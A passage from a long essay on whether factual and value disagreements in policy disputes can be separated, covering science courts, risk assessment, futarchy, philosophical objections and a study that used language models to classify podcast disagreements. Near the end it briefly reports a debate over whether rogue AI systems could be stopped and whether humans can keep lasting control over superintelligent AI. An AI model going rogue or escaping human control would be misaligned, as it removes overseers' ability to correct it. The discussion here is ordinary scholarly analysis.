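| The fields from these lines are likely to cause such effects | Nothing says how probable "likely" is |
| Nobody can show that the likely effects are harmless | A critic would have to prove that no hazard exists |

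Marino and Becker then rewrote the list. They now claimed that people who lived with the field of a specified line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from other people in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function. They suggested measures such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Researchers could test the claim by comparing exposed and unexposed people.

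One of the pro-line experts still found the new list almost impossible to judge. He wanted the exact strength of the field and a complete set of measurements, because otherwise Marino and Becker could respond to any negative result by naming something else to measure. Two others found the list specific enough to say that they disagreed with it, and the fourth did not comment.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one opponent considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur that he didn't. The two sides had been fighting for three years with almost no direct contact.

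The pro-line experts then declined to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, or that an untried procedure might go wrong.

Two of the three people who wrote this account were parties to the dispute, and it presents their opponents as the ones who refused to debate. Mazur says that he acted independently during the exercise and that the three decided to write together only afterwards. Readers can check the main result because the account prints both lists, and the second is plainly easier to test. The account's explanation of why the other side refused warrants more caution.

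### Minnesota

Minnesota came closest to holding a real science court, when farmers there were fighting another power line. *Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland, 1978) records the negotiations.

The state's Supreme Court ruled in favour of the two power cooperatives in September 1977. On 19 November, groups opposed to the line told the governor that they would support a science court even if construction continued. The cooperatives rejected the idea on 30 November, then changed their minds. The governor announced their agreement on 19 December. The next day, opponents of the line decided not to support a court unless construction stopped, and none of them came to the planning meeting in January.

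Neither side's behaviour is hard to understand. The cooperatives had just won in court and had little to gain from a hearing. The opponents had more to gain, but less so if the line went up while the scientists were talking. (The cooperatives did promise to correct any hazard that turned up, even if they had to dismantle the line.)

In *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, Banks (1980) concluded from this case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory disputes among scientists, but not once the public had become involved. Kantrowitz was more optimistic. Jurs reports his claims that the mere threat of a science court had brought the two sides together on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that the government had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Both examples seem to fit Banks's conclusion, since they were mainly arguments among specialists.

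### Mazur's lessons

Kantrowitz also ran a few informal hearings at universities, on missile defence and on the chemical leak at Love Canal in New York State. Mazur later drew four lessons from these hearings and from his own trial.

Separating facts from policy turned out to be easy. People could discuss whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made residents ill without discussing what anyone should do for them. The opposing experts also disagreed on fewer points than they had thought, and more careful wording settled some of their disputes.

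The few factual claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that nobody could settle, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore concluded that the science court did not need judges, because they would mostly have to rule that nobody knows. A referee who published one list of agreed facts and another of disputed ones would be enough.

Finally, the side that was losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the side that was winning had to be prodded.

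These lessons come from a few exercises run by the people who invented the idea. No decision depended on the university hearings, which probably made it easier for everyone to stick to the facts. The lesson about reluctant winners is more convincing, partly because it counts against the proposal and partly because the cooperatives in Minnesota at first behaved the same way.

### Cranor's objection

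The philosopher Carl Cranor thought separating facts from values would work badly for toxic substances. He argued in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (1993) that the main problem is how much evidence a court should require before it calls something a fact.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people exposed to a solvent develop a certain cancer, twice the rate of 10 out of 1,000 among unexposed people. By a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, but researchers conventionally require 5% or less. A court that followed this convention would report that nobody has established a link between the solvent and the cancer.

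Researchers have good reason to demand strong evidence, because a false finding can mislead later research. A health agency has more reason to worry about missing a real danger, so it might want to act on evidence that researchers would consider too weak. Choosing between these standards means deciding which mistake is worse, which is a value judgment.

The choice also favours sellers. Many laws let companies sell a substance until an agency shows that it is dangerous, so a verdict of "not established" usually keeps it on sale. The public may take that verdict to mean that the substance is safe.

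The court could report the numbers and let officials decide how much evidence is enough. Cranor expects this to fail because opposing scientists might agree only on raw results, such as how many mice developed tumours, from which most people would learn very little. This objection seems too pessimistic in the solvent case, since an official can understand a doubled rate and a 7% figure. It is more persuasive when the only evidence comes from mice and somebody has to work out what it means for humans.

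Cranor would rather have the public debate the data, the standard of evidence and the policy together. He concedes that toxic substances may not be a typical case. His objection applies best when the science is unsettled, mistakes in one direction do much more harm than mistakes in the other, and delay favours one side.

### A science court with citizens as the jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk revived the science court in her 2021 book *Politics and Expertise*, but dropped the rule that it should consider only facts. According to *Judging the Science*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, she thinks research on questions like climate change involves too many value judgments for scientists to provide neutral facts.

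Under her proposal, members of the public could start a case by petition on a policy question, such as which of three climate plans a country should use to meet its emissions target. The petitioners would argue one side with the help of scientists, and the court's staff would recruit scientists to argue the other. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would then make a recommendation, which politicians could ignore.

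This would deal with Cranor's problem, because the jurors could decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. But it would make their verdict harder to interpret. If the jury rejected a climate plan, a reader might not know whether the jurors thought it wouldn't work or thought it cost too much. The review describes no trial of the idea and raises other doubts, including that the most extreme and engaged groups might take over the process.

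### Assessing risks and managing them

By the early 1980s, critics had challenged the science behind American regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde insulation, among others. Congress wanted to know whether it would help to separate the people who assess risks from the people who write the rules.

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended no radical reorganisation, because the basic problem was missing data, which moving scientists to another office would not supply. But it did distinguish sharply between two activities, which its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* defines.

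Risk assessment describes the harm that a hazard may do to people's health. It has four steps:

1. Hazard identification asks whether a substance can cause a disease at all.
2. Dose-response assessment asks how much disease a given dose causes.
3. Exposure assessment asks how many people encounter the substance, and in what amounts.
4. Risk characterisation combines the second and third steps to estimate how much disease to expect.

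Risk management means choosing what to do. It requires value judgments, such as whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of reducing it is reasonable.

The Council knew that the factual stage involved judgment too. Regulators often care about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which animal tests are far too small to detect. Even the largest study at the time, with 24,000 animals, could only look for the dose that caused tumours in an extra 1% of them. So scientists test high doses and use a formula to estimate the effect of low ones.

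Suppose a dose of 100 units gives 10% of mice tumours. Here is what three formulas would predict:

| Assumption | Risk at 50 units | Risk at 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to dose | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 2.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Doses up to 2 units are harmless, and risk then rises in a straight line | 4.9% | None |

In a group of 50 mice, a 5% risk means two or three tumours and a 2.5% risk means about one, so the test could easily fail to show which formula is right. But at the dose people encounter, the first formula gives a risk 100 times higher than the second.

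The Council called such choices "inference options" and accepted that several could be scientifically plausible. If an agency picks the first formula because it would rather protect people too much than too little, it has made a value judgment during the factual stage. American law allows this. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes a 1980 Supreme Court ruling that lets an agency use cautious assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientific thought supports them.

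Unlike the science court, this separation lasted. In a history, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the 1983 report groundbreaking and says it has used the report's principles ever since.

### Why the public came back in

In 1996 the Council revisited the subject in *Understanding Risk*, which argues that even summarising a risk involves "complex, value-laden judgments", and that experts should discuss those judgments with the people affected.

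Many of these judgments come early, when someone decides what the assessment will cover. If scientists studying a polluted river count only cancers, for example, they leave out the loss of fishing before any official can weigh it. The National Academies warn that such choices can cause mistrust and conflict later. Earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. The National Academies quote one on nuclear weapons sites that recommended having the public help define the scope of the assessment.

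Members of the public may also know facts that the experts don't. For example, people who use a solvent know where they use it, and the 1983 report had pointed out that a solvent is more dangerous in a small, badly ventilated room than outdoors.

Residents can help choose which harms to study and describe how they live, while toxicologists still assess whether a chemical causes cancer and estimate the effect of each dose.

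There was little evidence that this approach works better. The National Academies give examples of it, but admit that nobody had carefully evaluated the results of many of them and that there was no clear definition of success. Studying more kinds of harm with more people also costs more. The 1996 report makes a good argument that the old division left something out, but it doesn't show how much decisions improve when the public takes part.

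### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different division in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a paper he first circulated in 2000. Under his system, called futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of how well the country is doing. Anyone can then bet on how a proposed policy would affect that measure, and the policy becomes law if market prices clearly indicate that it would help.

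Suppose the town with the speed limit tried this, and the council valued preventing a serious injury at 15,000 hours of travel time, halfway between Ana's figure and Ben's. The town's score for the year is its total travel time plus 15,000 hours for each serious injury, and a lower score is better.

The town then opens two markets for a contract that will pay $1 for every 1,000 hours in the final score. Trades in the first market count only if the town adopts the lower limit, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. Once the town has decided, it cancels the trades in the market whose condition wasn't met and refunds the money.

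| | Travel time (hours) | Injuries expected | Score (hours) | Contract price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old limit | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,150,000 | $1,150 |
| Adopt the lower limit | 1,050,000 | 6 | 1,140,000 | $1,140 |

These prices favour the lower limit. But if Ben really believes it will prevent only 1 injury, he expects a score of 1,185,000 and a payout of $1,185, so he should buy the $1,140 contract. Like paying people for correct survey answers, this discourages them from backing a claim just because it favours their side. Futarchy also doesn't require anyone to decide who counts as an expert.

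It has serious problems, though. In this example the two prices differ by less than 1%, so ordinary market noise could reverse the decision. The score also leaves out anything the council can't measure or forgot to include. Like any set of weights, it can't represent an absolute objection such as Carla's.

Another objection is that the prices may not show what a policy causes. Suppose the council uses the markets only for advice, and it sees early accident figures that traders haven't seen. It adopts the lower limit in bad years, when there would otherwise be 14 injuries, but not in good years, when there would be 6. The limit would prevent 4 injuries in either kind of year. Traders who know the council's habits will expect 10 injuries if it adopts the limit and 6 if it doesn't, so the prices will make a useful policy look harmful.

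Hanson proposes letting people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect what they know before the decision. The town could also make some decisions at random, because a coin toss doesn't depend on whether it is a bad year. This should work, but the town would sometimes choose a policy that traders expect to be worse.

Critics also worry that rich people could buy the result they want. Hanson replies that when someone pushes a price away from its true value, other traders can easily profit by pushing it back. In a laboratory market he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had a reason to push the price up, but prices were no less accurate. A market with few traders, such as one on a small town's speed limit, would have less protection.

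### How the trials have gone

No government has adopted futarchy. Hanson helped the US Defense Department design a related market on events in the Middle East, but the department cancelled the plan in 2003, soon after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

Most of the trials have been in cryptocurrency. Since late 2023 an organisation called MetaDAO has used markets to decide on proposals, such as how to spend its money. People trade its token in two markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the price is sufficiently higher in the first market. Other crypto projects have since adopted the system. This shows that an organisation can use markets to make decisions, but not that the decisions are better than a committee's would have been.

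In 2025 Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, compared a prediction market with its usual grants committee. Forecasters in the market predicted which projects would attract the most money to the network if they received a grant. The market's picks did somewhat better as a group than the committee's, but its forecasts were far too high. The forecasters were using play money, and the trial was too small and short to show which method is better.

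These trials have tested only half of Hanson's idea, because token holders mostly want the token's price to rise and so don't need to vote on values. A town or a country would first have to agree on a score, and Ana and Ben's disagreement would become an argument about what the score should include.

### Who asks the question, and who wants the answer?

All three systems depend on someone choosing which facts to ask about. Barry Casper, a science court critic quoted by Jurs, argued that this choice generally depends on values. In the power line dispute, for example, some farmers objected that the utilities could force them to sell their land, but Mazur's lists covered only health. If a court had found the line's fields harmless, many people would have taken that as a reason to build it, even though the finding wouldn't have answered the farmers' objection.

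The best remedy seems to be to ask policy makers what matters to them before asking the experts anything, as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver. In the 1996 report, a similar question goes to the public, and in futarchy it goes to voters through their representatives. People can still leave things out. If Wales had judged its speed limit by a score combining travel time and injuries, the government's hope of reducing loneliness would not have counted.

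A clear answer also isn't in everyone's interest. Field argues that politicians would rather blame science for an unpleasant decision than take responsibility for putting a price on people's lives. Kantrowitz easily got promises from presidential campaigns but couldn't interest elected officials in a procedure that would limit how they presented the facts. Futarchy would take even more power away from them.

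People who haven't taken a side may have the most to gain, but they rarely campaign for a hearing. Mazur, Marino and Becker argue that a credible report on fluoride in drinking water, for example, could sway undecided people even if it didn't change any activist's mind.

This may be why risk assessment lasted and the science court didn't. An agency can assess a chemical without the manufacturer's consent, while the court in Minnesota needed both sides to agree. Mazur's two lists might need less cooperation, since a university, or perhaps an AI, could compile them from public testimony, though it would miss some things. Mazur learned that Marino and Becker had misunderstood their opponent only by asking that opponent what he believed.

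## Can facts and values be separated at all?

Every method so far assumes that someone can state the facts of a dispute without taking a side on the values. Critics doubt this for four main reasons. Some words describe and judge at once, scientists need values to decide when evidence is strong enough, disputes over definitions seem to be about neither facts nor values, and every side can find facts in the research that suit it.

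Each objection is partly right, and together they show where dividing a dispute into facts and values is likely to go wrong. But none of them shows that the division is useless, and Mazur found that people at his hearings made it fairly easily.

### Words that describe and judge at once

If you call someone cruel, you describe what they do and also criticise them. Philosophers call concepts like this thick, a term from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Other examples are "selfish", "rude" and "brave". Concepts such as "good" and "wrong" are called thin because they express a judgement with little description. Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue against a sharp line between facts and values. A historian who writes that a king was unusually cruel seems to report a fact and condemn the king at the same time.

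The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out an influential argument from John McDowell, which runs roughly like this when we apply it to cruelty:

1. If "cruel" were a neutral description plus a judgment, someone could learn from the description alone exactly which acts to call cruel, without understanding what people condemn when they use the word.
2. Nobody could do this reliably for new cases.
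3. So "cruel" doesn't divide into a neutral description and a judgment.

If people need such words to state the facts of a dispute, they can't state those facts neutrally.

The usual reply is that people can often restate the descriptive part in terms that both sides accept. "Safe" is an easy case. Two people arguing about whether a road junction is safe can ask how many people are injured there each year, and then whether that number is acceptable. If they agree on two injuries a year and only one of them thinks that is too many, they have found a value disagreement that the word "safe" had hidden. People can also accept a description and reject the judgment that usually goes with it. Someone may agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to call it lewd, because they see nothing wrong with such displays.

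"Cruel" is much harder to restate. Suppose a government asks inspectors how common cruelty is in care homes. They could count blows, missed meals and locked doors, but they would miss a nurse who mocks a confused patient and wrongly include one who locks a door to stop a patient from wandering onto a road. To improve the list, they would have to ask whether each new case was really cruel. So people with different ideas of cruelty cannot simply accept the finding that "cruelty in care homes rose by 10%".

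Some philosophers think the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning are separate even when nobody can list the cases the word covers. Stephan Burton suggests that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This separates the description from the judgment, but people still have to judge which instances count. For example, choosing a benefit for yourself may be selfish if seven other people could each have had the same benefit instead, but may not be if only two could have.

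McDowell's argument also isn't enough to support the objection, because people can understand a judgment without sharing it. An atheist who has studied a religion can often predict which cartoons its followers will call blasphemous, and that prediction is an ordinary factual claim.

Disputes about a particular act rarely depend on a general word like "cruel". Two inspectors who disagree about whether it was cruel to lock one patient's door can still agree on how long it was locked, why, and how upset she was. The objection applies most strongly to statistics, laws and rules that use a thick word to cover cases nobody has described yet.

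### How much evidence is enough?

Cranor worried that a science court would have to decide how much evidence makes something a fact. The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a general version of this argument in 1953:

1. Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain.
2. So a scientist who accepts a claim must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
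4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgment.
5. So scientists make value judgments when they accept claims.

Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas points out that people outside science already take it into account. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because they consider convicting an innocent person worse.

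Suppose a chemist tests a village well and is 90% sure that it is clean. Closing a clean well would waste £10,000 on bottled water. Leaving a contaminated well open would cost more, but how much more depends on the contaminant. To keep the expected cost of a mistake as low as possible, she should call the well clean only if

chance it is contaminated × cost of leaving it open < chance it is clean × cost of closing it.

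| What the contaminant does | Cost of leaving a contaminated well open | How sure she must be that the well is clean | Her verdict at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the water taste bad | £40,000 | More than 80% | Clean |
| Causes serious illness | £990,000 | More than 99% | Not shown to be clean |

Her evidence is equally strong in both cases. Two chemists could also agree on the 90% but give opposite verdicts because they disagreed about how bad an illness would be. The villagers would probably think the chemists disagreed about the water.

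Something similar happened on a larger scale in the United States in the 1990s, when politicians and companies argued about which research was "sound science" and which was "junk science". Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, describes this as largely an argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates something such as a chemical.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims. The chemist can report that the well is 90% likely to be clean and let the villagers decide what to do. This also makes her result more useful, since someone who waters a garden needs less certainty than someone who mixes baby formula. Gregor Betz has more recently suggested that scientists who can't give a precise probability should hedge until nobody could reasonably doubt what they say. The chemist might report only that her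 test found no contamination and that such tests sometimes miss it.

Douglas answers that scientists make many uncertain judgments long before they report a result. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer.

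If a pathologist in a dioxin study calls too many doubtful slides cancerous, dioxin looks more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless regulation, while calling too many healthy makes it look safer and may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Any probability later calculated from such data depends on how the pathologists classified the slides.

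The pathologists could pass on their uncertainty instead. If 10 rats out of 50 clearly have tumours and another 8 are doubtful, the pathologists can report a cancer rate between 20% and 36% and let a regulator decide how cautious to be.

Douglas has two objections to this. One is that scientists often don't know how large their uncertainty is. For example, many studies take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Her other objection is that an estimate of uncertainty may also be wrong, so someone still has to decide whether it is good enough, which is the problem Rudner raised.

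The practical objection seems stronger. In the rat example, reporting the range makes the value judgment matter less, though it doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide which slides are doubtful, but a mistake about one slide changes an end of the range by only 2 percentage points, while forcing a verdict on all 8 doubtful slides could change the reported rate by 16.

Ranges can still be badly wrong. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) describes estimates of how fast water seeps through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade, researchers put the rate at between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, low enough for the site to meet safety standards. Then the government dug a tunnel and found signs that water containing traces of nuclear weapons tests had travelled 300 metres down in under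 50 years. Seven outside experts together gave a new range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

The department that sponsored the earlier research was also responsible for developing the site. Sarewitz quotes an analyst who thought the department's scientists had little incentive to question a low figure, and that this probably affected them without their noticing. Later attempts to repeat the tunnel findings gave inconsistent results, so it isn't clear how wrong the old range was. But a range that looks careful may still reflect someone's interests.

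Douglas thinks scientists could not keep to the facts by leaving the value judgments to an ethics committee, because the committee would need authority over every stage of the research, and often only the scientists would notice what could go wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, the physicists themselves wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that the chance was negligible.

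Even Douglas distinguishes facts from values. In her view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can never count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Inductive risk shows that values enter into factual research, but whether dioxin causes cancer at a given dose doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the regulations.

### When the argument is about a word

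Two people can agree on everything biologists know about a fetus and still disagree about whether it is a person. So their disagreement doesn't seem to be about facts, and it doesn't seem to be about values either, because they may both believe that it is wrong to kill a person. If both points are right, some disputes are about neither facts nor values.

Chalmers's method for such cases is to ban the disputed word and see what the two sides can still disagree about. If they were arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer, they can still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But if they were arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else of interest.

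Suppose an immigration officer says that a couple's marriage isn't genuine, and the couple's lawyer says it is. If the officer and the lawyer restated their positions without the word "genuine", they might turn out to disagree about facts, such as whether the couple live together or would have married without the visa. Or they might agree that the couple are fond of each other but married early because of the visa, and disagree about values, in this case whether the country should admit such couples.

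The dispute over whether a fetus is a person divides in a similar way. If the two sides stop using the word "person", they can separate the factual question of when a fetus begins to feel pain from the value question of when it is permissible to end its life. They may have agreed that killing a person is wrong only because each side used "person" to mean whatever they thought it was wrong to kill.

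The method doesn't always get this far. Two people might agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they can't use "conscious", "experience" or similar words, they may have no way to say what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks they still have a real disagreement, and that "conscious", like the moral "ought", is too basic to replace. Others believe that once we know what the mouse can do, there is nothing further to disagree about. If an argument about fetuses or animals depends on whether they are conscious, banning words will show the two sides where they are stuck but won't help them resolve the dispute.

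People also argue about words because the answer affects what they do. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine two cooks who agree on how a chili tastes but disagree about whether it is "spicy". If they call it spicy, they will probably stop adding spice.

People disagree about whether waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, is torture. The United Nations has defined torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once limited it to pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant body function. If one person uses the UN definition to say that waterboarding is torture and another uses the old American definition to deny it, both can be speaking truly. Plunkett and Sundell argue that the two still disagree, because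 each is recommending a way to use the word, and they call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. When the word affects how a government treats its prisoners, a dispute over its meaning is largely a dispute about values.

Not every value dispute works like this. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, two officials could both use the UN's definition of torture and still disagree about whether torture is ever justified. And two people can argue about whether Missouri is in the Midwest when neither cares about anything that depends on the answer.

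Most definitional disputes therefore don't need a category of their own, since the parties can drop the word and discuss whatever disagreement is left. Courts are an exception, because a judge who applies a law against torture has to decide what "torture" covers. The judge can still separate how earlier courts used the word from what treatment the law ought to forbid.

### When research makes the argument worse

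Sarewitz doesn't deny that science discovers facts. His objection is that it discovers so many:

1. Large environmental controversies involve more facts than anyone can combine into a single picture.
2. Which facts seem important depends partly on people's values.
3. More research produces more facts for each side to choose from.
4. So research often makes the conflict worse instead of settling it.

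He calls this an "excess of objectivity". Unlike motivated reasoning, it doesn't require anyone to misread the evidence, and both sides can be right about every fact they cite.

Scientists' fields can affect which facts they care about. In 2001, David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico. Their strongest critics, scientists who engineered crops, attacked the laboratory methods. Their supporters tended to study ecosystems. One ecologist admitted that the methods had flaws but thought at least the first half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that scientists who design crops naturally think about the intended benefits, while those who study ecosystems think about what could go wrong.

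Arguments about science can also hide what people care about. Sarewitz cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they wouldn't buy genetically modified food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. They would still object if they agreed on those facts, so their objection is at least partly about values. But World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict such food only on the basis of scientific evidence of risk, so opponents have to talk about risk. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that science is a poor stand-in for political debate because it often restricts the debate to people with credentials.

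Sarewitz therefore wants politicians and the public to deal with the values first. He suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone who makes a scientific claim in a public debate must also state their values and interests.

Later events partly support Sarewitz. In 2004, climate sceptics pointed out that satellites and weather balloons showed less warming than thermometers on the ground. He predicted that resolving the discrepancy wouldn't settle anything. Within a few years researchers had largely resolved it, mostly by correcting errors in the satellite and balloon data, and the political argument continued. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) complained that the controversy was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research.

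That doesn't show that the research caused the bitterness. Governments pay for research on questions that people are already fighting about, and people fight harder once expensive policies are being considered. Sarewitz also went too far when he called the idea of reducing uncertainty through research during a political controversy "incoherent". He noted that the official range for how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled had stayed at 1.5–4.5°C for over two decades, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C.

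The ozone layer is another difficult case for Sarewitz. Scientists identified one group of chemicals, CFCs, as the main cause of the damage, and governments agreed to phase them out. Sarewitz responds that diplomats were willing to act before scientists had answered the main questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. Both probably helped a lot, but without the research, nobody would have known which chemicals to ban.

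Roger Pielke Jr., who has written with Sarewitz, contrasted two situations in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. People in a building who hear that a tornado may be coming all want to survive, so information about its path will tell them whether to go to the basement. If the same people are arguing about abortion, no scientific report is likely to produce agreement. Pielke warned against treating the second kind of situation like the first. Sarewitz's argument applies best to large disputes in which people have different aims, and least to narrow questions in which they share an aim.

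People can't always tell which kind of dispute they are in, though. Ana and Ben's dispute is like the one about the tornado if the lower speed limit would prevent 1 serious injury a year, but more like the one about abortion if it would prevent 4. If the town had followed Sarewitz's advice and started with values, Ana and Ben might have spent months arguing about the worth of an injury before learning that it made no difference to their votes. It seems better to work on facts and values at the same time and check early whether the facts are likely to settle the matter.

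### Separating them well enough

Sarewitz's favourite example shows how far facts and values can be separated. Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election, and George W. Bush's certified lead there was 537 votes. Officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or more than one. A later unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for which ballots were valid. Sarewitz concludes, probably rightly, that experts could not have settled the election.

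But the two questions in the recount can be separated quite well. Choosing a rule involves a judgment about what makes an election fair. Once someone has chosen it, who won under that rule is a factual question, even if a hard one. Florida's problem was that by the time people argued about the rule, they could guess whom each version would help.

People therefore seem able to separate facts from values well enough for many decisions, even though they can't remove every value judgment from a factual claim. They can check this by running a sensitivity analysis on the value judgment in the claim.

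Suppose the town can estimate injuries from either police records, which miss some crashes, or hospital records, which include some injuries unrelated to traffic. The choice between them depends partly on which error seems worse. If the lower limit would prevent an estimated 6 serious injuries a year based on police records and 8 based on hospital records, the choice doesn't matter, because Ana and Ben both support the limit at either figure. If the estimates are 4 and 6, Ben's vote depends on which one the analyst uses, so the analyst should show him both.

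The answer can also differ between towns. In a town where the limit would have to prevent at least 7 injuries to be worth the delay, estimates of 6 and 8 would lead to opposite decisions, so the choice of records would matter a great deal.

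## Can AI systems find where a dispute is factual and where it is about values?

Mazur had to ask six experts to help him list the disputed facts about power lines. A language model can read hundreds of hours of argument without anyone's cooperation, so several research groups have used such models to work out what people disagree about.

AI systems seem good at picking out the arguments people make. It is much less clear whether they can tell a factual disagreement from a value disagreement, because hardly anyone has compared their labels with human judgments. They can also miss a value disagreement when people don't say exactly what they value.

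### Taking arguments apart

The most detailed method comes from Koçak and colleagues. In the September 2026 version of their study, they applied it to nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many scientists and technologists. Language models did almost all of the work, which went roughly like this:

1. Summarise what each guest said about the effects of AI, leaving out the host.
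2. Extract each conclusion and the premises behind it. Label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. If the argument has a gap, add the premise that the guest seems to have left unstated.
3. Sort the conclusions by topic and by whether they are optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about AI. Pair every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, unless both come from the same person.
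4. Check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, drop the pair.
5. In the remaining pairs, find claims that contradict each other, and label each contradiction by type.
6. Check whether each contradiction would disappear if the two people settled one of the others. If it would, it is a derived disagreement. If it wouldn't, it is a root disagreement.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each step separately. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

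For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control over an AI much smarter than humans. The models found seven contradictions between them, three of which were roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up? (forecast)
- If some AIs go rogue, can others stop them? (cause)
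- People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies. Does that history apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (current fact)

The root test is easy to get wrong. LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe by adding safeguards at each stage, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more. The models classed this disagreement as derived from the one about how gradually AI will improve. But Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve gradually and still doubt that anyone can keep it free of bugs. If the models made a mistake here, it doesn't make a factual dispute look like one about values, because both questions are factual, but the same kind of mistake could do so in another dispute.

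### What the podcast guests disagreed about

The researchers compared arguments on three topics: whether AI could wipe out humanity, what it will do to jobs, and whether AI companions are good for human relationships. The table shows the average share of root disagreements that were of each type. The figures in brackets show how common that type was among all the premises in the same arguments.

| Type | Human extinction | Jobs | AI companionship |
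|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests talked a lot about current facts but seldom contradicted each other about them. They disagreed more about what causes what and, on extinction and jobs, about what will happen. Together, these three types of factual disagreement make up about 85% of the root disagreements on extinction, 93% on jobs and 60% on companionship.

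Values mattered more in the companionship debate than in the other two. They were also slightly more common among its root disagreements than among its premises, but that difference could easily be chance, because the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. If we also count derived disagreements, the value share rises to 33.4%, still not significantly above what we would expect from the premises.

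Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her evidence but thought contact with real people was preferable, so their disagreement about companionship was about values.

Many apparent opponents didn't disagree. The models classified 82% of the opposing pairs on extinction as contradictory, compared with 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on companionship. For example, someone can believe both that AI companions comfort isolated people and that companies will use them to manipulate customers.

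These results depend partly on the kind of conclusion people were defending. LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about whether people can control AI, which is a factual question, so their disagreement was unsurprisingly about facts. They may also disagree about how much risk is worth taking for AI's benefits, but neither was defending a conclusion about that. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio discussed jobs, their conclusions were partly about whether governments should act, and two of their four root disagreements were about values. The low figure for extinction therefore suggests that values play a small part in arguments about how dangerous AI is, though they could play a much larger part in arguments about whether to pause its development.

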